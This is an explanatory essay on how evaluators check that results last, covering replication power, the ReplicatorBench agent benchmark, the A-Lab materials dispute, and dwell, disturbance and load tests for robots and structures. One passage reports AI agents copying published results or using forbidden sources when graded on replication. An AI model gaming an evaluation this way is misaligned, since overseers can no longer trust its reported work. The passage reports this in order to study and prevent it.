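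An evaluator can avoid some of this by deciding beforehand what the smallest useful effect is. If it is 0.2, the replication's interval of −0.19 to 0.39 includes both useless and useful effects, so the replication is inconclusive. A benchmark that grades only pass or fail will count some inconclusive results as failures.

### Why true findings often fail

A study's power is its chance of getting a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. The replication in the example needs an estimate of at least 1.96 × 0.15, or about 0.29, to be significant. If the true effect is 0.5, as the original study reported, the replication will be significant 92% of the time. If the true effect is 0.25, it will be significant only 38% of the time, so it will usually fail even though the effect is real.

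There is good reason to expect the smaller effect. The original study had a standard error of 0.2, so its estimate had to be at least 0.39 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.25, only studies that overestimate it by chance reach that threshold, and the estimates that reach it average about 0.51. When journals publish mainly significant results, a reported effect of 0.5 from a study of this size is therefore what one would expect from a true effect of half that.

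Replicators who base their sample size on the published effect will therefore often use too small a sample. The Open Science Collaboration's replications had an average power of about 92% by this calculation, but their real power was lower wherever the original had overestimated the effect. In the example, the replication would have needed about 3.8 times as many participants to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25.

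Low power makes failures much less informative than successes. Suppose that of 100 published findings, 50 reflect a true effect of 0.25 and 50 reflect no effect, and that the replications have a standard error of 0.15. About 19 of the true findings would pass, along with one of the false ones, because an effect of zero comes out significant in the original direction 2.5% of the time. Someone who relied on the 20 successes would rarely be wrong. But about 31 of the 80 failures would be true findings, so discarding all the failures would throw away most of the true findings.

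### Asking agents to replicate social-science claims

Replication could be cheaper if AI agents could do part of the work. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using 39 claims that human teams had already tried to replicate for SCORE. The human replication had met its preregistered criterion in 20 cases and missed it in 19. The benchmark includes only claims with a single clear test and complete records, so the near-even split isn't an estimate of how often such claims replicate.

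The agent first extracts the details of the original study and searches the web for new data that could test the claim. It then writes a preregistration, runs the analysis, and decides whether the result meets the criterion. An AI judge compares the agent's work at each stage with the human team's documents. Including failed replications matters because if every claim replicated, an agent could score perfectly by always agreeing with the paper.

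Agents did worst at finding data. Nguyen and colleagues could test this only on the 19 claims for which new data existed online. For 63% of these claims, GPT-5 found at least one of the sources the human team had used, but it found all of them for only 16%. The scoring would count a suitable source as an error if the human team hadn't used it. After this stage, the benchmark gives every agent the right data so that a failed search doesn't affect the later stages.

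When given the data, GPT-5 and o3 both scored about 95% on running the analysis, but their final verdicts were less reliable. GPT-5 agreed with the human team on 77% of the claims and o3 on 67%, while an agent that always answered "criterion met" would have been right on 51%. Because there were only 39 claims, GPT-5's figure has a 95% interval from about 62% to 87%, and its lead over o3 is four claims.

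Agents completed more analyses when they translated the original programs into Python, which AI models tend to handle well, but this caused some errors because the translated programs sometimes gave different numbers. A run could look successful to the judge even when the verdict on the claim was wrong. GPT-5 agreed with the human team less often when it had to write the analysis from the paper, without the team's code.

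ReplicatorBench uses new data but still grades the agent against a known answer, the verdict of one human replication. A replication with too little statistical power can miss a true effect, and an agent that correctly judged the effect to be real would then lose a point.

### An autonomous laboratory's new materials

A further difficulty in physical research is that repeating an experiment can reproduce a material without establishing what it is. In November 2023, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley reported that its autonomous laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that the compounds would be stable. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument recorded each product's diffraction pattern, the set of peaks that its crystal structure produces. Machine-learning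 programs then identified the compounds in the product. A synthesis counted as successful if the target compound made up more than half of the product.

Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop examined the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the automated fits matched the measured peaks poorly. A more general problem was disorder, in which different elements share positions in the crystal at random. This can happen in a real powder, but the calculations assumed that each element had its own positions. An ordered compound often produces extra peaks that the disordered version lacks. The critics judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

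Ceder replied that a person could analyse the diffraction data more carefully than the A-Lab's software had, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The two sides were partly judging different claims. Planning syntheses and making the compounds without human help is an achievement even if the products aren't new. But the paper had also claimed new materials, and that claim depended on identifying each product correctly.

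The critics didn't need to make any new samples. If another laboratory had followed the same recipes, it would probably have obtained the same powders, and the same software would have misidentified them in the same way. An evaluator of such claims needs a different method of identification, such as an expert's own fit of the diffraction data or a measurement that can detect whether the elements are ordered. The evaluator also needs to search for known compounds with the same structure.

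### What replication misses

Two teams can agree because they share a mistake. For decades, cancer researchers used the MDA-MB-435 cell line as a model of breast cancer, until genetic tests showed that it matched a line from a melanoma, a skin cancer. Any laboratory that ordered the cells and repeated a breast-cancer experiment could have got the same result and drawn the same wrong conclusion. New samples would have helped only if they had come from another tumour. AI agents built on the same model may likewise misread a paper in the same way.

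An agent graded on replicating an old paper may copy the published results instead of reproducing them. Blocking the original code helps, but agents may look for it anyway. Starace and colleagues found that agents had used forbidden sources in 10 of 646 runs, and gave those runs a score of zero. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) reserves its most recent papers for testing, which makes it less likely that a model has already learned the answers. Hiding the numbers and requiring a record of the calculation also makes copying harder. Human replicators know the original result too, and may stop looking for errors once they obtain it. Preregistration limits their choice of analysis but doesn't make them check a match as carefully as a mismatch.

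Finally, a real effect can hold only in the setting where it was tested. In 1999, Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek tested the same strains of mice in three laboratories at the same time, keeping equipment and procedures as similar as possible. Some behavioural differences between strains still varied by laboratory. A replication in the original laboratory would have missed this. But a replication that changes the setting may fail without refuting the original claim. Critics of the 2015 psychology project cited a study that asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, which was replicated by asking Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

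However, differences in setting probably don't explain most failed replications in psychology. In 2018, the Many Labs 2 project tried to replicate 28 findings with more than 15,000 people from 36 countries and territories. About half replicated, and those that failed overall tended to fail nearly everywhere. When a claim is supposed to hold widely, replicating it in several deliberately different places can show whether a finding is false or only holds locally. A single replication can't show this, however large it is.

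## Waiting to see whether a physical state lasts

An evaluator can catch some fragile physical results by watching for longer before deciding whether the task succeeded. A badly stacked block may fall within seconds, whereas replicating an experiment can take years. How many fragile results this catches depends on what has to stay true and for how long.

### Success at one moment, at the end and over time

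*Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes et al., 2023) tested policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements, on TriFinger, a robot with three arms surrounding a cube 6.5 cm wide. In the pushing task, a policy has 15 seconds to move the cube to within 2 cm of a target. In the lifting task, it has 30 seconds to raise the cube to a target in the air and turn it to within 22 degrees of a target orientation.

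Let g(t) be 1 when the goal condition holds at time t and 0 when it doesn't, and let the run end at time T. Momentary success requires only that g(t) = 1 at a single t. The table shows three ways of scoring a whole run, with results for the researchers' best policies in 3,840 pushes and 2,400 lifts on real robots.

| Measure | Definition | Pushing | Lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at any time | g(t) = 1 for at least one t | 98% | 87% |
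| Success at the end | g(T) = 1 | 92% | 67% |
| Share of time in the goal | Average of g(t) over the run | 78% | 52% |

Every run that ends in the goal must have reached it, so the difference between the first two rows is the share of runs that reached the goal and then lost it. That was 6% of pushes and 20% of lifts, or about 480 lifts. Dropping the cube was common in the lifting task, partly because the robot's fingers vibrated and it had only a noisy estimate of the cube's position.

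Gürtler and colleagues use success at the end of a run as their main measure, because the cube is unlikely to be in the goal then unless the policy has held it there for some time. But this still checks only a single moment. A cube sliding through the centre of the pushing target at 10 cm/s is within 2 cm of the centre for 0.4 seconds, and it would pass if the run ended during that time.

A dwell-time criterion requires the goal condition to hold, g(t) = 1, throughout a period of length d. Suppose a robot lifts the cube into the goal at 12 seconds, drops it at 14, gets it back at 20 and loses it again at 29. This 30-second run succeeds at some time, fails at the end and has the cube in the goal for 37% of its length. It passes a 5-second dwell test but not a 10-second one. It also fails the 5-second test if the dwell period must be the last 5 seconds of the run. An evaluator who wants the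 cube to stay where the robot put it should therefore specify when the dwell period falls as well as how long it lasts.

### How long an object takes to settle

An object that rocks or swings after a robot lets go of it often behaves roughly like a weight on a damped spring:

x″ + 2ζωx′ + ω²x = 0.

Here x is the distance from the resting position, ω is the natural frequency in radians per second, and ζ is the damping ratio, which is 0 for an object that swings forever and 1 for one that only just returns without swinging. When ζ is well below 1, the size of the swings shrinks in proportion to e^(−ζωt). It reaches 2% of its starting value when ζωt = ln 50, or about 3.9, which gives engineers their rule of thumb for the settling time:

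settling time ≈ 4 / (ζω).

An object that rocks once a second has ω = 2π, or about 6.3. It takes about 13 seconds to settle with a damping ratio of 0.05, but only about 3 with a ratio of 0.2. A fixed wait of 5 seconds would therefore be long enough at the higher ratio but much too short at the lower one.

Evaluators usually care about the size of a swing in millimetres rather than as a percentage of its starting size. A swing that starts at size A takes ln(A/b) / (ζω) seconds to shrink to a tolerance b. With the lighter damping, a 2 cm swing needs about 9.5 seconds to shrink to 1 mm. These formulas are only a rough guide for a block that rocks on its edges, and they don't apply to one that is slowly sliding or about to topple.

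### Why low speed is not rest

A simple way to check that an object has come to rest is to measure its speed. Suppose that the limit is 5 cm/s and that an object rocks 2 cm either way once a second. Its position is x = 2 sin(2πt) cm, and its speed is the size of 4π cos(2πt), which peaks at 12.6 cm/s. The share of time it spends below the limit is

(2/π) × arcsin(5/12.6) ≈ 26%.

This time comes in two stretches of about 0.13 seconds per cycle, when the object slows to change direction. The object therefore looks most still when it is farthest from its resting position.

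A check of one randomly chosen frame would pass this object about a quarter of the time. A program that checks 20 frames a second and stops at the first slow one would pass it every time, within half a second. Requiring a dwell time of 0.2 seconds would reject it, because no slow stretch lasts that long.

The frames also have to be close together. If an object swung back and forth once every half-second and a camera took frames at the same interval, a first frame that caught the object at the end of a swing would be followed by identical ones. The object would look still and pass a dwell test of any length.

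A dwell time can't make up for a speed limit that is too generous. An object that rocks less than 0.8 cm either way once a second, or 2 cm either way every four seconds, would pass a 5 cm/s limit however long the evaluator waited. A second limit, on how far the object moves during the dwell time, can catch this rocking if the dwell time is long enough for the movement to show. An object that drifts at 1 mm/s moves only 0.2 mm in 0.2 seconds, but 1 cm in 10 seconds.

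### A handover scored before it is finished

Wang used a simulated cube-passing task from ALOHA, a two-armed robot system. The robot's right arm lifts a cube and hands it to the left arm. The task's standard score counts the left gripper's first touch as a success, so Wang added two stricter criteria.

For "strict" success, the left gripper alone must hold the cube for half a second, all within 2 seconds of the standard success, and the cube must not return to the table. A gripper counts as holding the cube if both its fingers have touched the cube within the last 0.2 seconds and the cube is clear of the table and more than 1 cm above its resting height. For "held" success, the policy runs for another 5 to 10 seconds, and the left gripper must hold the cube throughout the final half-second.

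The table compares five policies trained on the same 40 human demonstrations and tested from 600 starting positions. HAVM is Wang's own method, and its scores are averages over 18 trained versions.

| Policy | Standard success within 8 s | Standard success within 24 s | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAVM | 74.6% | 76.4% | 64.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 68.2% | 78.8% | 70.2% |
| SmolVLA | 62.5% | 65.2% | 60.8% |
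| X-VLA | 61.0% | 75.2% | 68.0% |
| ACT | 59.5% | 71.7% | 65.3% |

HAVM ranked first under the 8-second limit, second under the 24-second limit and fourth on strict success. Its strict score was 12.4 points lower than its 24-second score, while the other policies dropped by between 4.4 and 8.6 points. HAVM's strict score was clearly lower than Diffusion Policy's, but too close to ACT's to tell which of the two was better.

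The standard score can also hide the effect of a design choice. HAVM looks up similar moments in its demonstrations and corrects the movements it finds. When Wang gave the correction step two of the closest matches instead of four, the standard score stayed the same, but the policy's handover completion rate fell by 6.5 points.

The strict test also fails some handovers that succeeded. In one variant of HAVM, 183 runs passed the standard test but failed the strict one, and in 120 of them the left gripper was still holding the cube ten seconds later. Many of these handovers were complete but too slow for the 2-second window, so part of HAVM's fall in the ranking may reflect slow handovers rather than failed ones.

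An evaluator can avoid this error by giving the robot longer to begin its hold, without shortening the hold. In Wang's results, the verdicts after 5 and 10 seconds agreed in 99.5% of runs, so the extra 5 seconds added almost nothing for this task. This suggests that evaluators can run a small pilot with a long wait to find out how much shorter the wait could be in the main test.

### Policies that undo their own success

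Many simulated tests stop as soon as the goal condition is met, so they can't show whether the policy would later undo its result. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) compared this with letting every run continue for a fixed 300 steps. They tested three policies from the π family, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The policies sometimes reached the goal and then undid their work before the run ended.

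Ending a trial at the first success gives a policy help it won't have in use. A robot in a kitchen has to detect for itself that it has put the cup down, or it may pick it up again. One MolmoSpaces task tests this ability by requiring a robot searching for an object to signal when it has finished, and a wrong signal counts as a failure. The same rule would work for stacking or placing objects, with the dwell time starting at the robot's signal.

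The policies also made many failed attempts before succeeding. In successful runs of a task that required lifting an object by 1 cm, the oldest of the three policies, π0, grasped and let go an average of 4.6 times before it reached the goal. The newest, π0.5, averaged 2.7 times. A longer run gives such a policy more chances to succeed, but also more time to undo a success. Extending a run can therefore raise but not lower the score for success at any time, while it can raise or lower the score for success at the end.

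Waiting is also useful before a run. The researchers simulated each scene for about 20 seconds before saving it, then removed objects that kept jittering. Without this step, an evaluator might blame a policy for knocking over an object that would have fallen anyway.

An evaluation that isn't testing whether a result lasts can count success at any point during a run. *MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) records a success when a task's conditions are met during the run. It tests whether robots follow changed instructions, such as a request for a block of a different colour, and a robot that picks up the right block and then drops it has still understood the request.

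Even for this purpose, a brief contact can mislead, because a gripper may brush against one block on its way to another. Li and colleagues therefore also record the first candidate object that the robot moves by at least 5 cm. This keeps an accidental touch from counting as a choice, just as a dwell time keeps a momentary pass through the goal from counting as success. In eleven scenes that required choosing an object, the robot moved one it had not been asked for in 84.6% of failed runs. These results are good evidence about what the policies chose, but the success scores don't show that the objects stayed in place.

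### Requiring every released object to settle

A check of the final state can overlook an object that the robot put down badly earlier in the run. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, monitor whole runs for eight kinds of unsafe behaviour, including collisions, unstable grasps and contamination of food. One of their rules covers every object that the robot handles for the task, including a pan or tray used along the way:

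□(released → ◇settled).

The square means "at every step" and the diamond means "at some later point", so whenever the robot releases an object, the object must eventually settle. Without a deadline, the monitor couldn't report a violation until the recording ended. Huang and colleagues therefore give the object 5 seconds to settle (100 frames at 20 frames per second).

Detecting the release is also difficult because the simulator's contact data can show a grasp as lost for a single frame while the object is still in the gripper. The monitor ignores such a gap if the gripper and object never separated before the grasp resumed. Otherwise, a robot carrying a cup steadily across a kitchen could appear to have released it several times without letting it settle.

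The researchers tested seven policies on simulated household and tabletop tasks. Depending on the policy, between 29% and 42% of household runs broke at least one safety rule. Successful runs had 0.7 to 4.1 violations for every 100 occasions on which a rule applied, and the rate in failed runs was 1.7 to about 7 times as high. These figures combine all eight kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how often a released object failed to settle.

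The monitor rarely raises false alarms. On recordings of people controlling the robot in the household tasks, it reported violations in 0.73% of its checks, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A human reviewer agreed with all 81 violations it reported in recordings of household and tabletop tasks. Adjusting six of its seven numerical thresholds, one at a time, did not change its verdicts on the recordings.

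The evidence that the monitor catches most violations is weaker, because the reviewer looked at only 19 cases that it had passed. People also tend to put objects down properly, so their recordings probably contain few cases close enough to a threshold for changing it to matter.

Some runs in LIBERO, the set of tabletop tasks, end with the gripper still holding the object, so the monitor can't apply the settling rule. Testing whether the object settles would mean continuing those runs until the robot has let go and the 5 seconds have passed.

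### What waiting costs

On real hardware, the main drawback of waiting is the robot time it takes. Gürtler and colleagues limited the number of learning methods they compared to keep robot time manageable. Their results for the lifting task cover 36 trials of 30 seconds each, or 18 minutes in total. Waiting another 10 seconds after every trial would add 6 minutes. The evaluator can reduce the added time by waiting only when a run appears to have succeeded.

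Even if no hold failed during those 6 minutes, the result would establish fairly little. Assuming holds fail at a constant average rate, 360 seconds without a failure rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/360 per second, or one failure every two minutes. Ruling out an average of one failure per hour would take about three hours without a failure.

Waiting takes fewer resources in simulation than on a physical robot. A 10-second wait in the ALOHA task takes 500 simulation steps, compared with 1,200 for a full 24-second run. The SafeManip monitor works on recorded data, so its checks need no extra simulation unless the recording stops too early.

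Accurate sensing is harder outside a simulator. TriFinger's cameras estimate the cube's position ten times a second, with a typical delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, while the policy acts 50 times a second. Five consecutive control steps can therefore depend on the same measurement, so a dwell time of five steps might be no better than a single-frame check.

Sensor errors in individual frames can also make a steady hold fail the test. If a sensor wrongly reports a lost grasp in 2% of frames, and these errors are independent, the chance of 25 correct frames in a row is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. A half-second dwell test would then reject about 40% of steady holds. Allowing short gaps, as Wang does, reduces this problem, but if the allowed gap is long enough, it could hide a real slip. Huang and colleagues read exact positions and contacts from the simulator, and note that using their rules on a real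 robot would require estimating these from the robot's sensors.

### What waiting misses

A dwell test catches only the failures that happen while the evaluator is watching. Suppose a propped-open lid stays up for 10 minutes on average and is equally likely to fall at any moment. A 10-second dwell test would catch the fall less than 2% of the time, and the test would have to last half an hour to catch it 95% of the time. Gradual failures, such as a sagging shelf or a weakening glued joint, may be impossible to see in the first few minutes.

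An object may also stay in place only because a controller is still running. Wang's held criterion keeps the policy active, which makes sense for a handover because the left gripper is supposed to keep holding the cube. A stack of blocks should stand without the robot's help, so the gripper should move away before the dwell time starts. MolmoSpaces partly addresses this in its placing tasks by requiring the container or surface to support at least half of the object's weight. An object hanging from the gripper fails that test, but one the gripper is only steadying could pass.

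Switching the controller off before the wait shows whether the object can stand without the robot's help, but not whether the policy would later undo its own work. If the robot will stay on in use, the evaluator needs to wait once with the policy running and once without it. Neither wait shows whether the object would survive a shake or an added load.

A robot can reach a stable state by damaging something on the way, for example by scraping a plate along a wall before setting it on a table. In SafeManip's plating and serving tasks, successful runs had about 10 violations for every 100 occasions on which a rule applied, compared with about 6 across all runs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to robots reaching the goal through unsafe contact. MolmoSpaces partly addresses this problem by failing a placement if the robot moves the receiving container more than 10 cm or turns it more than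 45 degrees. Detecting scratches, spills or excessive force would require a record of the whole run or an inspection of the objects afterwards.

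## Disturbing a physical result or removing its support

Waiting can show that a physical state lasts when left undisturbed, but not how much disturbance it could withstand. An object can stay in place for hours and still fall at the first touch. Applying a push, shake or load of known size directly measures some of this tolerance.

### How a motionless object can be about to fall

Suppose a robot sets down a block that weighs 10 newtons (about 1 kg) and is 10 cm wide and 20 cm tall. Part of the block sticks out over the edge of a table, and its centre of mass is d centimetres in from the edge. If someone pushes steadily on the top of the block, towards the edge, it tips when the push has a greater turning effect about the edge than the block's weight:

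F × 20 > 10 × d, so F > d/2 newtons.

A block that stands entirely on the table tips about its own bottom edge, 5 cm from its centre, so toppling it takes 2.5 newtons. If the block overhangs the table and its centre of mass is only 1 mm in from the table's edge, 0.05 newtons, roughly the weight of a sheet of office paper, is enough. In a still room, both blocks would pass a dwell test of any length. A push of 1 newton would topple the overhanging block and leave the other standing.

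The difference is even greater for a quick knock, which must supply enough energy to lift the centre of mass over the tipping point. That takes about 0.12 joules for the block in the middle of the table and 0.00005 joules for the one at the edge, about 2,400 times less. A steady push and a knock therefore measure different margins, and the evaluator should choose whichever is closer to the disturbances expected in use.

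### Shaking and pulling a grasped object

*ARMFUL* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used disturbances both to select training data and to test the trained robot. The robot picks up objects too large for its gripper, such as chairs and storage boxes, by wrapping its whole arm around them. *ARMFUL* first searched for suitable grasps in simulation. A grasp passed the basic test if the arm raised the object 10 cm clear of the table and held it there for at least 2 seconds.

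Each grasp that passed then went through a stress test of five trials. One trial used the original joint angles, and the other four shifted each joint by up to 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. In every trial, the arm swung the object from side to side five times, 0.3 radians (17 degrees) each way, at 1.1 swings per second. The simulator also applied a force of 30 newtons for half a second, pulling the object toward the opening in the arm's wrap. The researchers kept a grasp only if the arm still held the object in all five trials.

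These are fairly severe disturbances. Thirty newtons is the weight of about 3 kg. If the swing is smooth, its peak acceleration is 0.3 × (2π × 1.1)², or about 14 radians per second squared. An object half a metre from the arm's base would then accelerate sideways at up to 7 m/s², about 70% of gravitational acceleration. Requiring five successes out of five makes the test stricter. If the trials were independent, a grasp that held in 90% of trials would have a 59% chance of passing, and one that held in half of them would have a 3% chance.

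About 1.7 million grasps survived, covering 793 objects. The researchers set aside 140 of the objects for testing and used the grasps for the rest to train a model that proposes a grasp from an object's three-dimensional shape. They compared it with three alternatives. One always wrapped the arm around the object at half its height, and another reused a stored grasp from the most similar object in the dataset. The third was the same kind of model trained on an equally large set of grasps that had passed only the lifting test. The table shows how often each method lifted the object in simulation, and how often it still held the object after the same shake and pull.

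| Method | Training objects: lifted | Training objects: still held | New objects: lifted | New objects: still held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap at half height | 54.6% | 46.4% | 54.3% | 45.5% |
| Reuse of a stored grasp | – | – | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Model trained on lift-tested grasps | 81.5% | 76.7% | 67.4% | 61.6% |
| Model trained on stress-tested grasps | 85.4% | 81.8% | 69.9% | 63.8% |

Without the disturbance, an evaluator would have overestimated the methods by 4 to 9 points. The disturbance didn't change their ranking, but it revealed that the half-height wrap dropped about one in six of the objects it had lifted. The best model dropped about one in 11 of the new objects and one in 24 of the training objects.

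Training only on grasps that had survived the stress test raised success after the disturbance by 5.1 points on training objects and 2.2 points on new ones. On new objects, both models kept hold of about 91% of what they lifted, so the gain came from lifting more objects rather than holding them more firmly. The trials with shifted joints may explain this, because a trained model rarely reproduces a grasp exactly and probably benefits from examples that still work when the angles are slightly off. The 2.2-point gain is rather uncertain, because the researchers repeated the evaluation with five random seeds but did not vary the training run.

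On a physical robot, the method lifted ten IKEA products in 70 of 100 attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the object left the table and stayed up for 2 seconds, with no shake or pull, so these attempts don't confirm the results of the simulated disturbance tests. The real robot lifted two heavy, smooth products in 11 of 20 attempts, but when Yu and colleagues replayed the same movements in the simulator, 19 succeeded. Every object in the simulator had the same mass and friction, so a simulated shake may be too gentle a test for a slippery product.

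A disturbance can also be part of the object's normal use. In *GRASPA 1.0* (Bottarel, Vezzani and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for physical robots, the robot lifts an object 15 cm and holds it for at least 5 seconds. It then turns the object 45 degrees one way and back, 45 degrees the other way and back, and tilts it 30 degrees towards the table. Each movement takes about 2 seconds. The stability score is the share of the five positions the robot reaches without dropping the object, averaged over five attempts, with a failed grasp counting as zero.

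The researchers tried this on a humanoid robot called iCub, leaving out the final tilt. The robot lifted and held a banana in four of five attempts, but its stability score was only 20%. A can of crisps scored 100% on both tests. Results for a mustard bottle depended on its position. In three layouts, the robot held it in five, four and five of five attempts, with stability scores of 80%, 15% and 100%. The 15% came from a place where the robot's cameras were poorly calibrated, and GRASPA leaves such places out of its overall score. The individual scores are rough because each is based on only five attempts, but holding an object still was clearly a poor guide to whether the robot could move it.

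### Changing the starting conditions is a different test

Robotics researchers also use "perturbation" for changes they make before the robot starts work, which test the robot's skill rather than the durability of what it has produced. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) altered the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings in LIBERO's tabletop tasks. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks often failed completely when an object started somewhere else. On one set of tasks, moving the objects reduced the success rate of two of the three models to zero, while the third, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time.

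The failures suggest that the models had memorised movements. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, a robot told to pick up the dressing grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

None of this shows whether a correctly placed object would stay where it was. Zhou and colleagues require only momentary success, so a robot could get a perfect score even if every object it placed was about to fall. A robot that can work with only one arrangement of objects might still build a stack that survives any reasonable push.

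The same physical change can serve either purpose, depending on when the evaluator makes it. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies, among other changes, hidden changes to an object's mass or friction. Giving the robot a heavier cup at the start tests whether it can adjust its grip, while adding weight to the cup once it is on the shelf tests the placement.

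Evaluators can also disturb the robot while it works. *HiFun* (Huang, Huai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robot hand averaged 98.3% success on six real tasks and remained robust to such disturbances. This is good evidence that the robot can recover from a slip, but not that a finished stack will stay up after the robot has gone.

Testing a skill also takes many more runs than testing a single physical result. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports a success rate from 200 runs for each combination of task set and type of change in LIBERO-PRO. An evaluator checking whether one particular shelf is safe needs only that shelf and a suitable load.

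### Loading bridges designed by AI

*BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has language models design bridges in Besiege, a construction game with simulated physics. Each bridge rests across a gap without being fixed to the ground. The simulator places cargo at the bridge's centre and steadily increases the cargo's weight from zero until the cargo sinks into the gap. The weight at that point is the bridge's maximum load, and a design succeeds if this exceeds a set minimum.

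The standards body ASTM (2018) distinguishes proof tests, which show that a structure can support a specified load, from tests to failure. BuildArena tests bridges to failure, so it measures how much margin a bridge has as well as whether it passes. Testing a real bridge this way would be expensive because it destroys the bridge, but BuildArena's bridges are simulated.

Nine leading models from 2024 and 2025 each made 64 attempts at each of three gap widths. The best, GPT-5, succeeded in 86% of attempts at a gap of 5 units, 59% at 10 units and 11% at 20 units. At the widest gap, only one other model succeeded, in 3% of its attempts. Newer models may do much better, so these figures are more useful as evidence that the test can separate strong designs from weak ones than as a measure of what current models can do.

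The researchers also gave the model Seed-1.6 the test results for 18 of its failed designs so that it could revise them. Thirteen passed on the second attempt, and all 18 had passed by the fifth. The revised bridges may be stronger in general, but because every round put the same cargo in the same place, the model may instead have strengthened the centre and left the bridge likely to tip under a load nearer one end. Moving the cargo for the final test would show which of these happened.

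### Load tests on concrete floors

Civil engineers have used proof tests for about a century. Kesner, Larosche and Ziehl, in *Load Testing*, describe the procedure in the 2014 edition of the American Concrete Institute's building code. It starts from the dead load D, which is the weight of the structure and its permanent fixtures, and the live load L from people, furniture and the like. For a floor that carries no roof, snow or rain load, the test load is the larger of

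1.15D + 1.5L and 1.3D.

With a dead load of 5 kilopascals and a live load of 2, the test load is 8.75 kilopascals, 25% more than the 7 the floor carries in normal use. The dead load is already there, so the engineers add the other 3.75 in four steps. They leave the full load in place for 24 hours and measure how far the floor has sagged. Then they remove the added load and measure again 24 hours later.

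The floor must show no sign of failure and must meet one of two limits. Either its maximum sag is no more than l²/(20,000h), where l is the span and h is the floor's thickness, or no more than a quarter of that sag remains after the 24 hours without load. For a floor 20 cm thick with a span of 6 m, the first limit is 9 mm. If that floor sagged 12 mm, it could still pass if no more than 3 mm remained after the 24 hours.

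The recovery limit helps distinguish bending from damage. Sound concrete mostly springs back, so a large permanent sag suggests that the load has opened cracks or stretched the steel inside. A very stiff floor may sag so little that measurement errors hide the recovery, so it is reasonable to accept a small maximum sag instead.

Other rules use different loads and times. Justia's *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* includes a test for existing structures that no other standard covers, which applies twice the design load for 24 hours. The structure must recover at least 75% of its maximum sag within 24 hours of unloading. The US federal rule for manufactured homes, eCFR's *Structural load tests*, requires each tested assembly to carry its dead load plus 1.75 times its live load for 12 hours. Inspectors can measure the remaining sag 12 hours after unloading.

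Passing such a test typically doesn't show how much more the structure could carry, according to a committee report available through GlobalSpec. The report traces the sag formula to the early twentieth century and recommends more meaningful criteria. Kesner and colleagues add that the 24-hour test mainly examines bending and doesn't consider shear, in which one part of a member slides past another. Shear failures can be sudden, so a floor that sags very little during the test might still be close to failing in shear.

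A newer test applies and removes the load repeatedly. Engineers check whether the sag stays in proportion to the load, and how much of it remains after each cycle and at the end. The test fits into one day and gives them more information about how the structure responds. The concrete code has allowed it since 2019.

### Pressure tests on pipelines

According to eCFR's *Pressure Testing*, a new steel pipeline for hazardous liquids generally has to withstand at least 125% of its maximum operating pressure for 4 continuous hours without leaking. If nobody can visually inspect the pipe for leaks during the test, it must also go at least another 4 hours at 110% or more without leaking.

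The high pressure makes dangerous defects fail while the pipe is full of water instead of oil, and the hold gives small leaks time to show. The high pressure also provides a margin against later damage. A pipe that survives 125% of its maximum operating pressure would have to lose at least a fifth of its strength before it failed at that maximum (1 − 1/1.25 = 20%).

How long that margin lasts depends on how fast defects grow. If growth lowered the pressure the pipe can withstand by 1% of the operating pressure each year, the margin would last at least 25 years. At 5% a year, it might last only five. The US pipeline regulator PHMSA warns that operating stresses can enlarge smaller defects until the pipe fails, so a pass should count only for a limited time. Regulations require operators to reassess certain pipelines periodically, and a repeat pressure test is one accepted method.

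### Switching off the pumps after a groundwater clean-up

Sometimes the best way to test a result is to remove its support. Many groundwater clean-ups pump polluted water to the surface and treat it. While the pumps run, cleaner water flows quickly through sand and gravel, and samples from the wells may meet the clean-up target even though pollutants remain in clay or stuck to soil grains. When pumping stops, the water moves more slowly and has more time to pick up these pollutants, so concentrations can rise again over months or years.

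Guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2013 and 2014 therefore separates monitoring into two phases. In the first phase, the operator tracks each well until the pollution falls to the target. The second phase begins only after treatment has stopped affecting conditions at the well, and the agency recommends at least eight samples for it. A well meets the target if the upper 95% confidence limit on the average concentration is no higher than the target and the trend does not suggest that the concentration will later rise above it.

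For the solvent trichloroethylene, the US drinking-water limit is 5 micrograms per litre. Suppose eight samples average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The upper confidence limit is

4.2 + 1.895 × 1.5/√8 ≈ 5.2,

so the well fails even though its average is below 5. With an average of 3.5 and the same variation, the limit is 4.5 and the well passes this part of the test. If the operator takes a sample every three months, collecting eight takes 21 months, on top of the time the groundwater needs to settle.

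### Choosing the disturbance

A disturbance must be strong enough to expose weak results but no stronger than the task required them to withstand. A stack of cups that falls under a 30-newton pull isn't defective if it only had to survive someone bumping the table. The evaluator can start with the largest disturbance the result will face in use, add a margin for uncertainty, and check that the resulting disturbance won't damage a sound example.

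Suppose the push needed to topple a stack is normally distributed, with a mean of 3 newtons for sound stacks and 1 newton for fragile ones, and a standard deviation of 0.5 newtons for both. The evaluator's choice of push then determines how many sound stacks are wrongly failed and how many fragile ones are wrongly passed.

| Steady push | Fragile stacks that stay up | Sound stacks that fall |
|---|---|---|
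| 1.5 newtons | 16% | 0.1% |
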